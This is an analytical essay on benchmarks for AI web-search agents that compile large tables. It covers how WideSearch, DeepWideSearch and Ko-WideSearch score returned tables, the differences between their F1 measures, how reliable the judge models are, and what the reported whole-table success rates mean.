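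The risk that agents will find the answer tables online is a particular concern for WideSearch, whose tables are public. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a new way for agents to use the web, still scored agents on the same 200 WideSearch questions in October 2026, fourteen months after their release. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system of cooperating search agents, uses these questions alongside GISA. The same risk applies to DeepWideSearch, because 135 of its tasks have the same tables as WideSearch. The puzzles in these tasks make a direct match on the question less likely, but an agent that has worked out the entity could still come across the table.

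Jeong therefore publishes the code that builds and scores tables but, apart from a file of sample tasks, releases the evaluation data only on request. This follows the practice of GAIA and BrowseComp, which also try to keep their answers away from search engines. It makes independent checking harder, because anyone looking for errors in the reference tables has to request them first. Jeong also compared the questions with 5,744 from eight other benchmarks and found no close matches. This comparison guards against reusing a question whose answer is already public, but it does not keep the new answers from becoming public.

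GISA lets some of its answers change. Its annotators marked 223 questions as stable for at least three years and 150 as live, and the team has committed to updating the live answers every month. Copies of the live answers become less useful as the facts change.

Zhu and colleagues see a sign of memorisation in the results for Kimi K2.5, the newest model they tested on GISA. It answered 41 of the 223 stable questions (18.39%) exactly right but only 17 of the 150 live ones (11.33%), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The live questions may also be harder for that model. A more direct test would be to search the agents' logs for pages that contain the reference tables.

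## Scoring a returned table

A program compares the agent's table with the reference table and uses a language model where exact text matching would be too strict. The WideSearch program (Wong et al.) reads the table, matches its columns and rows to those of the reference, compares the paired cells and computes the scores. DeepWideSearch (Lan et al.) builds on this procedure. Ko-WideSearch (Jeong) keeps the general outline but compares cells using only fixed rules.

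### Reading the table and pairing its rows

WideSearch's scoring program first looks for a Markdown table, a plain-text format in which vertical bars separate the columns. An answer without one scores zero on every measure. A table also scores zero if it has the wrong number of columns or a heading that means something different from the requested one. Small differences in a heading's wording don't lower the score, because a language model matches each heading to the reference heading with the same meaning.

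Jeong's program can read Markdown, comma-separated values and JSON, but it gives zero to an answer that it cannot turn into rows. Such a zero may mean that the agent searched badly, or that it found the facts and returned them as a numbered list. To help tell these apart, Jeong reports how often each system returned a readable table. Solar-Open-2-preview, a model from Upstage AI, did so on 62.7% of tasks. Its mean row F1 was 24.4 out of 100 over all tasks, or about 39 over the tasks where it returned a readable table.

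Agent designers can guard against these losses. *A-MapReduce* (2026), a system for wide-search tasks, checks the format of its output and has the model repair only the invalid parts. It also instructs the agent to copy names exactly from the source and never to put two entities in one cell.

Next, the program matches the rows of the two tables that describe the same entity. A language model receives the key values from both tables and lists the pairs that refer to the same thing. This can require knowledge of the subject. In an example from Wong and colleagues, where the entities are AI models, "doubao-1.6" has to be paired with "Seed-Thinking v1.6". Matching also requires judgement about what counts as one entity. The same example pairs "o3 (high)" with "O3", ignoring the setting in brackets, but keeps the thinking and non-thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash apart because the reference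 table lists them separately.

The program then joins the two tables on the key columns. A returned row with no match in the reference is extra, and a reference row with no match in the agent's table is missing. One unrecognised name therefore creates both an extra row and a missing one, and the agent loses credit for every cell in the row. This could happen in the concert task, where the key is the date, the question asks for the form "4th June, 2011", and the column requires an exact text match. If an agent writes "June 4, 2011" throughout, its score depends on the language model pairing all 533 dates correctly.

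Jeong's program pairs rows one to one. If an agent lists the same airline twice under slightly different names, one row can earn credit and the other counts as extra.

None of these steps checks the order of the rows, although the concert task requires chronological order. An agent could apparently shuffle all 533 concerts and still get full marks. *SGR-Bench* (2026), another test of search agents, scores order separately by taking every pair of rows that appear in both tables and computing the share that are in the right relative order. If an agent lists three concerts and swaps the last two, two of the three pairs are still in order, for a score of 67%.

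### Comparing the cells

After pairing the rows, the program compares them cell by cell. In WideSearch, each column has its own rule, which annotators chose when they made the task. In Ko-WideSearch, the rule depends on the type of value.

| Type of value | WideSearch | Ko-WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Close enough under the column's rule | Within 5%, ignoring units and thousands separators |
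| Date | Same date in any format | Same at the coarser precision, so a year matches a full date in that year |
| Web address | Same link after clean-up | Same site and path |
| Name or place | Exact match or judge model | Same text after clean-up, or sufficient overlap |
| Description | Judge model | Cautious text match |

A single task usually mixes several rules. EvalScope shows the settings for Wong and colleagues' task about the top universities in five subject areas. The subject, university and three rankings must match the reference exactly, and the home page needs a matching link. The judge model checks only the application deadline and the fee. If the reference lists more than one fee amount, the judge must also check that the agent gave them all. No rule covers the reference table's country column, so a wrong country seems not to affect the score.

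The judge model scores one column at a time. It receives the reference values, the agent's values and a criterion for the column, and gives each pair a 0 or a 1. In the printed example, "1mtokens" is an acceptable answer for "1m", while "128ktokens" is wrong for "200k". The judge receives no web pages, so it can check whether two values mean the same thing but not whether the reference is right. Wong and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the default judge.

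An empty cell and a wrong value both score 0 in the same example. An agent that cannot find a fact therefore loses no points by guessing, even though a user would usually prefer a gap to a made-up figure. The instructions can offset this by specifying a phrase for missing values, as in the GPA task, because an invented number is then wrong.

Jeong tells agents to leave unknown cells blank, but the scoring doesn't reward this. If the reference marks a value as genuinely absent, the program leaves that cell out of the score, so an agent that invents a value there gets the same score as one that leaves it blank.

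### Precision, recall and F1

The program now counts how much the agent got right. Suppose the reference contains *r* units, the agent returns *a* units, and *c* of those are correct. Then:

- precision = *c* / *a*
- recall = *c* / *r*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*a* + *r*)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that returned a single correct row when the reference had 100 would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 1% and an F1 of about 2%.

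The F1 measures use the same formula but count different units. Membership F1 counts entities, and an entity is correct if its key has a match in the reference. Row F1 counts rows, and a row is correct only if its key and every attribute are right. Cell F1 counts individual cells. Whole-table success is 1 if every returned row is correct and none is missing (*c* = *a* = *r* for rows), and 0 otherwise. It is 1 exactly when row F1 is 100%.

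These measures can diverge widely. Suppose the reference table has ten rows, each with one key and three attributes, for a total of 40 cells. Agent A returns six perfect rows and misses the other four. Agent B returns all ten rows but gets one attribute wrong in each.

Agent A returns 24 cells, all correct, so its cell precision is 100%, its cell recall is 24/40 = 60%, and its cell F1 is 2 × 24 / (24 + 40) = 75%. Agent B returns 40 cells, 30 of them correct, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 75%.

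| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell F1 | 75% | 75% |
| Row F1 | 75% | 0% |
| Membership F1 | 75% | 100% |
| Whole-table success | 0 | 0 |

Judged by cell F1 alone, the two agents look equally good, but their tables need different repairs. Someone correcting Agent A's table has to find four missing entities without knowing how many are missing. Someone correcting Agent B's table has the full list of entities but must recheck 30 attributes to find the ten wrong ones. Under whole-table success, both agents fail, as would an agent that returned nothing.

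Agents A and B tie at 75% only if key cells count. If only attributes counted, Agent A would still have a cell F1 of 75%, but Agent B would fall to 20/30, or 67%. The settings for the university task suggest that key cells should count, since they list both key columns as required and give each its own rule. Counting keys favours agents that find the right entities but fill in their attributes badly, especially in narrow tables. In a table with one key and one attribute, an agent could find every entity, get every attribute wrong, and still have a cell F1 of 50%.

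F1 also rewards some guessing. Suppose an agent could add a row with probability *p* of being correct. Adding it raises the expected number of correct rows by *p* and the number returned by 1. The expected F1 goes from 2*c* / (*a* + *r*) to 2(*c* + *p*) / (*a* + *r* + 1), which is higher whenever *p* exceeds *c* / (*a* + *r*), or half the current F1. Agent A, with a row F1 of 75%, would gain on average from adding any row with more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. For whole-table success, if the rest of the table is perfect, the agent should add a row only if its chance of being correct is above 50%.

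### Conflicting names for the measures

Row F1 means the same thing in the three main benchmarks, but item F1 and column F1 do not. In WideSearch and DeepWideSearch, item F1 is the score for single cells. In Ko-WideSearch, Item-F1 is the score for entities, a score called Column-F1 in DeepWideSearch. Ko-WideSearch also has a Column-F1, but it covers the attribute cells of rows that the scoring program has already paired, so missing entities do not lower it.

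Agents A and B would get these scores under the published definitions:

| Name and benchmark | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item F1, WideSearch and DeepWideSearch | Single cells | 75% | 75% |
| Item-F1, Ko-WideSearch | Entities | 75% | 100% |
| Column-F1, DeepWideSearch | Entities | 75% | 100% |
| Column-F1, Ko-WideSearch | Attribute cells in paired rows | 100% | 67% |

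Agent B scores higher than Agent A on one benchmark's Column-F1 and lower on the other's, although neither table has changed. Comparing Item-F1 scores from Ko-WideSearch and WideSearch is just as misleading, because Ko-WideSearch's score measures how well an agent finds names, while WideSearch's measures how well it fills a whole table.

Jeong's paper describes its four measures as the WideSearch ones, but WideSearch (Wong et al.) defines only three: success rate, row F1 and item F1. It has no column F1, and its item F1 counts cells.

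In DeepWideSearch, Lan and colleagues define Column-F1 as the F1 over the key columns. The definition is also ambiguous for tables with a two-part key, because it could mean checking each column separately or checking the combinations. The provincial election table, for example, has 17 provinces and two elections. An agent that listed only the later election would get every province right but only 17 of the 34 combinations. Its membership F1 over combinations would be 2 × 17 / (17 + 34), or 67%.

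DeepWideSearch measures depth with core entity accuracy, which is whether the agent identified the entity that the question describes without naming. This measure is separate from Column-F1 because an agent can identify Lin Dan and still miss most of his tournaments.

### Averages over runs and tasks

An agent can return a different table each time it tries the same task. Wong and colleagues and Lan and colleagues therefore run each task four times and combine the results in three ways. Let *T* be the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs. For run *i* of task *t*, let *S*ₜᵢ be whole-table success (1 or 0) and *F*ₜᵢ be an F1 score. Then:

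- Avg@N = (1 / *TN*) × Σₜ Σᵢ *S*ₜᵢ for whole-table success, and the same with *F*ₜᵢ for an F1 score
- Pass@N = (1 / *T*) × Σₜ maxᵢ *S*ₜᵢ
- Max@N = (1 / *T*) × Σₜ maxᵢ *F*ₜᵢ

If four runs of one task have row F1 scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 100%, one of the four tables is entirely right. Whole-table success for that task is therefore 25% on Avg@4 and 100% on Pass@4. Row F1 is 62.5% on Avg@4 and 100% on Max@4.

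Avg@N is the best guide to what a user would get from a single attempt. Pass@N and Max@N pick the best run by using the reference, which a user does not have, so they show what an agent could achieve if something else could reliably choose among its tables. They never fall as *N* increases, so a Pass@4 and a Pass@128 are not comparable. Max@N takes the highest score for each measure separately, so the best row F1 and the best cell F1 may come from different tables.

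Jeong ran each task once, but measured the variation between runs by running three systems three times on 30 tasks. The standard deviation of row F1 was 1.6 to 4.0 points, depending on the system, and Jeong concludes that differences of more than about five points are robust. That threshold is cautious for variation between runs, which should be smaller over all 228 tasks, but it does not account for the chance that a different set of tasks would favour a different system.

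These averages give every task the same weight, so a table with 16 rows counts as much as one with 533. The mean F1 can also differ from the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, which can look like a mistake. Suppose an agent finds one of ten qualifying rows on one task, with no wrong rows, and returns a perfect table on another. Its F1 scores are 18% and 100%, which average 59%. Its mean precision is 100% and its mean recall is 55%, which have a harmonic mean of 71%.

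*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), which tests models on tables that contain errors, warns that its averaged F1 is not the harmonic mean of its averaged precision and recall. The same is true of the WideSearch results. For Claude Sonnet 4 working as a single agent, Wong and colleagues report a mean cell precision of 67.4% and a mean recall of 55.3%. The harmonic mean of these is 60.7%, but the reported cell F1 is 57.9%. An averaged F1 can be lower than the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall, but never higher.

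### Whether the judge model is accurate enough

Wong and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with expert grading. They took 200 answers from commercial search systems, one for each task, and had experts mark every cell right or wrong against the reference table. They then scored the same answers with four judge models.

Agreement with the experts was 98.0% for GPT-4.1, the default judge, 97.8% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 in its non-thinking mode, 98.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98.3% for o4-mini.

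The 98% agreement between automatic and human scores is high, but it partly reflects revisions that Wong and colleagues had already made to the tasks to make the two agree. Agreement could be lower for agents that write their answers in a different style.

The figure also includes cells scored by fixed rules. In the concert task, the judge marks only the city and the venue, which make up 40% of the cells. If the judge caused all the disagreements in a table like that, a 2% disagreement rate overall would mean a 5% rate among the cells it marked. Disagreements should be less common in tasks with mostly numbers and dates than in tasks with many descriptions.

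If the program misjudges 2% of cells, cell F1 can shift by only about two points. Row F1 is more sensitive because one wrongly rejected cell makes the whole row fail. If the program wrongly rejected 2% of correct cells at random, about 10% of correct five-column rows would fail, and a true row F1 of 40% would appear as 36%. Comparisons between agents would be less distorted than the scores themselves, as long as the errors affected all agents to a similar degree.

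Whole-table success requires the program to accept every cell, so one wrongly rejected cell fails a perfect table. A program that misjudges 2% of cells would make about 20 errors in a table of 1,000. If the errors were independent, a perfect table of 100 cells would pass 13% of the time, and one of 1,000 cells would almost never pass. For a perfect 1,000-cell table to pass 95% of the time, the program could wrongly reject only about one correct cell in 20,000. A test on 200 answers that reports a single agreement rate cannot show whether the program meets that standard.

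A judge's actual errors are probably much less damaging than this calculation suggests. A judge is unlikely to reject a value that is identical to the reference, so most of its mistakes probably involve loosely worded or partly correct answers. Because it marks a whole column at once, it may also repeat one mistake down many rows of the same table instead of spreading mistakes across many tables. People working alone got a fifth of their WideSearch tables entirely right, which would be very unlikely if the judge rejected 2% of correct cells at random.

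However, judge errors are more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse, unless an agent makes many tables with only one mistake. A perfect table fails after one wrong rejection, whereas a table with five wrong cells passes only if the judge wrongly accepts all five. Having people recheck the tables that failed by one or two cells would show how often the judge fails a correct table. Wong and colleagues do not report such a check.

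The choice of judge matters because two judges that each agree with people on 98% of cells could disagree with each other on up to 4%. A table might then pass under one judge and fail under the other, even if the judges' average scores are almost the same.

Evaluations use different judges. EvalScope follows the scoring procedure of Wong and colleagues and notes that they recommend GPT-4.1 for comparable results, but lets users choose the judge. Scoring in EvalScope always requires a language model, because pairing the headings and key values depends on one even if every attribute has a fixed rule. RLinf's *WideSeek-R1 Evaluation*, a guide to testing the WideSeek-R1 system, sets aside eight graphics processors for the judge, which therefore can't be GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not release that model for others to run. The guide also uses a copy of WideSearch with "several data fixes", so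 both the judge and the reference tables may make its scores differ from others.

### Scoring by fixed rules

Fixed rules avoid these differences between judges. Anyone with the Ko-WideSearch data and an agent's answers can reproduce the agent's scores exactly, without paying for a language model or depending on a company to keep one available. However, fixed rules can reject a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, such as "Gangwon Chuncheon" for "Chuncheon, Korea", which a person would accept.

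Jeong measured this effect by using GPT-5.4-mini to recheck rejected values in columns of names, places and free text. The model judged whether each value referred to the same thing as the reference. It could accept a different spelling or a different level of detail in a place name, but not a different entity or an invented detail. The recheck raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points across nine systems.

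Stronger systems gained more when the judge reviewed cells that the rules had rejected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 45.0 to 49.9 and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 45.9 to 49.8, while Qwen3.6-35B rose from 16.2 to 17.0. The judge accepted 35% of the rejected cells it reviewed for GPT-5.5 but only 9% for LG's K-EXAONE-236B. The rules alone therefore understated the difference between strong and weak systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also moved ahead of Gemini-3.1-Pro, but its 0.1-point lead is too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs.

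The nine systems do not include the four with the highest row F1, so the effect at the top of the ranking is unknown. Jeong also reports new scores for row F1 but not for whole-table success, where accepting one more cell can turn a failed table into a successful one.

After the second pass, Jeong counted 796 cells that were still wrong. In 328 the agent had named a different region or district, in 269 a different entity, in 164 a wrong value, and in 35 something of the wrong category. This suggests that most of the remaining errors are factual rather than differences in wording. A single inexpensive model made the decisions, so the evidence would be stronger if people had checked a sample.

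The second pass also covered only cells that the rules had rejected, so it could only raise the scores. Some of the rules are lenient. Under the 5% tolerance, a governor elected at 60 could appear in the table as 62. In a close election, the loser's vote share would be accepted as the winner's, because 49.5% is within 5% of 50.5%. Matching names by overlapping text could accept answers that are too vague, such as "Korea" for "Chuncheon, Korea". Without a review of accepted cells, it is unclear whether the rules make the scores too low or too high overall.

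The check that selected the benchmark's columns used the same rules, so a column of vote shares could pass it even if the two sources differed by a percentage point or two.

*SGR-Bench* has trained reviewers write rules for each task that convert an answer into a standard form before a program compares it with the reference. The rules cover punctuation, dates, units, abbreviations and a short list of alternative names that the reviewers have checked against the source. They do not fill in missing values, correct factual errors or merge entities that are separate in the source.

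Having reviewers list each entity's alternative names makes the scoring repeatable and lets anyone inspect the decisions behind it. It also takes more work for each task, and it fails when an agent uses a valid name that no reviewer listed. That risk grows with the size of the table. Reviewers can list the alternative names of sixteen universities fairly easily, but the concert task would require them to cover every venue on Taylor Swift's tours over 15 years.

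## How often agents get the whole table right

Agents rarely produce a perfect table. In WideSearch's 2025 results, the best system did so in about one run in twenty. On Ko-WideSearch, whose tables are much smaller, the best system in June 2026 did so about one time in five. Both rates depend on table size and on how the evaluators counted repeated attempts.

### WideSearch in 2025

Wong and colleagues tested seven model configurations, first as single agents and then in a multi-agent setup, where a main agent splits the question and hands the parts to sub-agents. They kept both setups simple and did not, for example, tell single agents to review their work or main agents how finely to divide a task. They also tested the web-browsing modes of three commercial assistants.

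The table gives mean whole-table success over four runs, in per cent, with Pass@4 in brackets.

| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent | Commercial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5 (9.0) | 5.1 (9.5) | 3.0 (5.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 2.3 (5.0) | 3.6 (6.5) | 2.5 (5.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 (5.0) | 2.0 (6.5) | 4.3 (8.0) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (thinking) | 2.6 (5.0) | 2.5 (5.5) | – |
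| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (non-thinking) | 1.0 (3.5) | 2.1 (4.5) | – |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1 (3.5) | 3.0 (6.5) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4 (1.5) | 0.8 (3.0) | – |

Each system's result is based on 800 tables, from four runs of each of the 200 tasks. The multi-agent o3 system got 41 tables entirely right, and the single o3 agent got 36. This difference is too small to show which setup is better on this measure, though their F1 scores differ more clearly.

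The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded almost three times as often in Google's product as in the single-agent setup, while o3 did worse in OpenAI's product than in either test setup. Wong and colleagues put the commercial assistants' success rate at around 5%. That is close to their Pass@4 scores, but their average success rates on a single attempt are lower, at 2.5–4.3%.

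Almost all of the 17 systems in the table did worse in Chinese than in English, and only o3's commercial assistant did equally well in both. Multi-agent o3 succeeded on 7.5% of English runs and 2.75% of Chinese ones, and Claude's commercial assistant fell from 5% to zero. The Chinese tables have about twice as many cells on average, which probably explains part of the gap. Language alone is a less likely explanation, since Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao come from Chinese companies and also did worse in Chinese.

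The paper is a better source for these results than the project's leaderboard, where Wong and colleagues give higher Pass@4 scores for six of the seven single agents. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has 9.0% on the leaderboard and 5.0% in the paper. The higher scores match the paper's results for the English tasks alone.

### The 7% in the conference version

In their 2026 ICLR abstract, Wong and colleagues report a best result of 7%, up from 5%, but don't name the system. A secondary source, the summary of the conference paper on the website Paper Notes, attributes the increase to GPT-5, which is absent from the 2025 results. It lists GPT-5 at 7.3% in the multi-agent setup and 6.9% as a single agent. The other success rates in the summary are the same as in 2025, so the best result seems to have risen because a model was added, not because the tasks or scoring changed.

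The ranking of GPT-5's single-agent and multi-agent versions also depends on the metric. The multi-agent version had the higher mean, but the single-agent version had the higher Pass@4, at 13.5% against 12.0%.

### WideSearch scores from 2026

Later papers use the same tasks but do not always report the same measure. *Table-as-Search*, from February 2026, reports a success rate of 9.1% for its system running on Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. It labels this figure Max@4, the best of four runs, and compares it with 6.5% for the multi-agent version of the same model with thinking, which is the Pass@4 score in the table above. The new system improved on that baseline but did not set a record, because multi-agent o3 had already reached 9.5% on the same measure. Comparing the 9.1% with o3's mean of 5.1% would wrongly make the new system look almost twice as good as o3.

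*Web2BigTable* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for compiling large tables, also uses the name Max@4 for the best of four runs on every measure. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains a team of agents by reinforcement learning, uses Max@4 only for F1 and keeps the original name, Pass@4, for whole-table success, where the two names mean the same thing.

Other evaluations report cell F1, which gives much higher scores. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to models from many developers, uses WideSearch to compare four search providers, each with limits of 1, 5 and 25 rounds of searching. It emphasises that the benchmark counts a task only when every cell matches, but it ranks configurations by cell F1. On 11 August 2026, the top configuration was GPT-5.6 Sol using Perplexity's search with a limit of 25 rounds, which scored 84.0%.

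The highest mean cell F1 in the 2025 table of Wong and colleagues was 62.2%, so 84.0% is a large improvement. The whole-table success rate is therefore likely to be above 7%, but cell F1 alone is not enough to tell how far above. In 2025, for example, multi-agent Kimi K2 had a higher cell F1 than multi-agent o3 (61.2% against 57.3%) but produced fewer perfect tables (3.0% against 5.1%).

Scores from the same generation of models also vary widely with the setup. *Web$hell* reports a mean cell F1 of 65.8% on a random sample of 100 WideSearch tasks for a group of existing search agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a different model in the GPT-5.6 family. That is only a few points above the best result of 2025, and neither it nor OpenRouter's 84.0% represents the GPT-5.6 family as a whole.

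### DeepWideSearch

On DeepWideSearch, Lan and colleagues tested three open-source agent systems (WebSailor, Smolagents and OWL) with different models, and also ran models without tools. The format is the same as before, with Pass@4 in brackets.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 2.39 (3.64) | 1.25 (2.73) | 0.34 (1.36) |
| Smolagents | 0.91 (0.91) | 0.11 (0.45) | 0.45 (0.45) |
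| OWL | 0.68 (1.36) | 0.0 (0.0) | – |
| No tools | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.9 (1.82) | 0.30 (1.36) |

The 2.39% average success rate that the abstract gives for state-of-the-art agents is the average over four runs of one system, WebSailor with Claude Sonnet 4. The mean over all the agent systems was 0.75%.

The three models in the table averaged 0.72% without tools, so the ability to search made almost no difference on this measure. Most of the perfect tables came from the easier part of the benchmark, the 135 tasks adapted from WideSearch, where agents succeeded 1.23% of the time. On the 85 tasks built from deep-search questions, they succeeded 0.15% of the time, or in four of 2,720 runs.

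With counts this low, a few tasks can decide the ranking. WebSailor's 2.39% is 21 perfect tables out of 880, and its Pass@4 of 3.64% means they all came from eight questions. Claude Sonnet 4's mean success rate without tools was equal to its Pass@4, so it must have solved the same two questions in all four runs.

### Ko-WideSearch

Jeong tested twenty newer systems in June 2026. Each system had one attempt at each of the 228 tasks and up to thirty rounds of tool use, with several calls allowed per round. Row F1 appears alongside whole-table success because the two metrics rank the systems differently.

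| System | Whole-table success (%) | Row F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.7 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5 | 41.6 |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 9.7 | 24.4 |
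| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.0 | 45.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| A.X-4.0 | 4.4 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.0 | 16.2 |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.6 | 23.0 |

On the 228 tasks, GPT-5.5 got 44 tables entirely right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 37. If these tasks are a sample of the tasks one might ask, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 15% to 25%, so its lead over the Claude Opus models is uncertain.

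Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have the same row F1, but Pro completed twice as many whole tables. This can happen because row F1 includes partial credit for incomplete tables. For example, an agent has a row F1 of 50% if it fills half its tables perfectly and gets no rows right in the rest, or if it gets half the rows right in every table. Its success rate is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

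Jeong gives a similar explanation for why Solar-Open-2-preview got more tables entirely right than GPT-5.4-mini despite a much lower row F1. It succeeded on some short tables but did very badly on many of the others. Jeong therefore treats whole-table success as the outcome that matters but ranks the systems by row F1, which separates them better.

A low success rate also raises the cost of each perfect table. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per task, or roughly $4.50 per perfect table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.23 per task, or about $1.90 per perfect table. On DeepWideSearch, WebSailor with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.40 per question, or almost $60 per perfect table. The actual cost would be higher, because someone still has to check which tables are perfect.

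### How accurate each cell has to be

Suppose an agent returns the right rows, fills each cell correctly with probability *p*, and makes errors independently across cells. A table of *n* cells is then perfect with probability *p*ⁿ, so *p* must be 0.5^(1/*n*) for a 50% chance of a perfect table.

The average English WideSearch table has 939 cells, so an agent would need 99.93% accuracy, or one error in about 1,350 cells, to get the whole table right half the time. The average Ko-WideSearch table has 64 attribute cells, so the agent would need only 98.9% accuracy, or one error in about 93 cells. The next table shows the chance of a perfect result at other levels of accuracy. Its last column uses the average size of a Chinese WideSearch table.

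| Accuracy per cell | 64 cells | 939 cells | 2,001 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 53% | 0.008% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 39% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 82% |

An agent with 99% cell accuracy on both benchmarks would look fairly dependable on Ko-WideSearch and almost useless on WideSearch. By the same calculation, raising cell accuracy from 99% to 99.9% on a 939-cell table would increase the success rate by almost forty points.

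Agents are far less accurate than this, but they complete whole tables more often than they would if their errors were independent. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3% on the attribute cells of the Ko-WideSearch rows it had found. If its errors were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of filling even 16 cells correctly at that accuracy. Yet it completed 19.3% of the tables, which average 64 cells. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the tables, leaving others with none.

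There are several reasons to expect this. One page may supply many rows, so its accuracy affects many cells. An agent that misreads a definition, such as which year a film belongs to, may repeat the mistake down a whole column. An answer in the wrong format loses every cell. Some tasks are also easier than others.

Repeated runs support the last explanation. If multi-agent o3 had the same 5.1% chance of success on every WideSearch task, it would have succeeded at least once in four independent runs on about 19% of tasks. It did so on only 9.5%. Its 41 perfect tables came from 19 tasks, and on those tasks it succeeded in more than half of its runs. The 5.1% average therefore combines a small group of tasks that o3 completed fairly often with a large group that it never completed.

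When Jeong pooled the Ko-WideSearch results by number of rows, row F1 was 35.4% for sets of 8 to 15 entities, 31.2% for 16 to 30, and 35.0% for larger sets. Jeong concludes that larger sets are not harder, which is true of the average row. But whole-table success may still fall with size, because a longer table has more rows that can go wrong. Row F1 measures the share of rows that are right, so it would stay flat even if errors were independent rather than clustered.

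### Why the three benchmarks' rates are not comparable

Agents have improved, but the roughly fourfold difference between 5% in 2025 and 19% in 2026 does not measure by how much. Jeong tested none of the models in the WideSearch results table, and the Ko-WideSearch tables are smaller. They average only about 90 cells, even with the key columns included, while just two of the 200 WideSearch tables have 100 cells or fewer.

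Other differences may make a perfect table easier or harder to achieve. Ko-WideSearch makes it easier by leaving out columns on which two sources often disagreed and by allowing small differences in counts and large measurements. But its fixed rules can reject a correct name in unfamiliar wording that the WideSearch judge model might accept. Its tasks require searching the Korean web, and its agents had a fixed limit on rounds. The quality of the reference tables may also differ.

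WideSearch and DeepWideSearch are closer to each other, since they share many tables and some models. Success rates on both are close to zero, which can hide a large difference in the quality of the tables. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 2.3% of WideSearch runs as a single agent and on 2.39% of DeepWideSearch runs in WebSailor, but its row F1 was 31.7% on the first and 16.9% on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had success rates of 1.5% and 1.25%, while its row F1 fell from 30.0% to 12.5%. The agent systems differ, so these gaps in row F1 don't isolate the effect of hiding the entity.

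To measure progress, someone would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same tools, judge and number of attempts. To measure the effect of table size, they would need to run the same agent on small and large tables with otherwise similar content.

### What 128 attempts achieved

Wong and colleagues also ran Kimi K2 as a single agent up to 128 times on each task and recorded the best result for each measure. One attempt produced a perfect table about 1% of the time. After 128 attempts, the best cell F1 averaged close to 80%, but the agent had produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks.

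They conclude that finding a single fact is not particularly hard, but getting all the facts right together is. The gap between the two scores fits this view but does not fully establish it. A best cell F1 of 80% means that even the best of 128 tables has many missing or wrong cells. Some of these facts may have turned up in other attempts, and others may never have turned up. Counting the share of reference cells that at least one attempt got right would distinguish these cases. If nearly all of them were covered, the problem would be assembling and checking the facts, whereas many uncovered cells would mean that some individual facts were hard for this agent to find.

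If attempts were independent and every task had the same 1.1% chance of success on each one, about three quarters of the tasks would have had a success within 128 attempts. Instead, more than 80% had none. For a task with no success in 128 attempts, the chance per attempt is probably below about 2% and may be zero, so running the same agent again is unlikely to solve most of these tasks. Errors in the reference table could also explain some of the failures.

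The results after 128 attempts also overstate what a user could get from 128 runs, because Wong and colleagues used the reference table to pick the best attempt.

### How often people succeed

Wong and colleagues tested how well people do alone by drawing ten English and ten Chinese questions at random and giving two to each of ten people. The participants could use any tools, including AI assistants, and take as long as they needed to feel sure their answers were complete. Their mean cell F1 was 82.4% and their mean row F1 was 69.2%, but only 20% of their tables were perfect.

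That is four tables out of twenty. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%, and the true uncertainty may be larger because each person contributed two tables. People probably did better than the agents of 2025, but the whole-table results are weak evidence for this. An agent with GPT-5's 7.3% chance on every task would get at least four out of twenty right about 5% of the time. The difference in row F1 is more convincing, since the best agent in the 2025 table averaged only 38.5%, but the agents' averages cover all 200 tasks, and the paper includes no agent scores for the twenty that people attempted.

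Wong and colleagues should have been able to give a better estimate using their separate study of how long tasks take. Two people worked independently on each of 100 tasks, and the team compared their accuracy to keep the better record. Those 200 attempts would give a much narrower interval, but the paper reports only the times and page counts.

OpenRouter's agent later reached a cell F1 of 84.0%, slightly above the 82.4% that people reached. The tasks and search tools differ, so this does not show that the agent is better than a person. But it does mean that the earlier scores of 20% for people and 5% or 7% for agents are a poor guide to the current gap.

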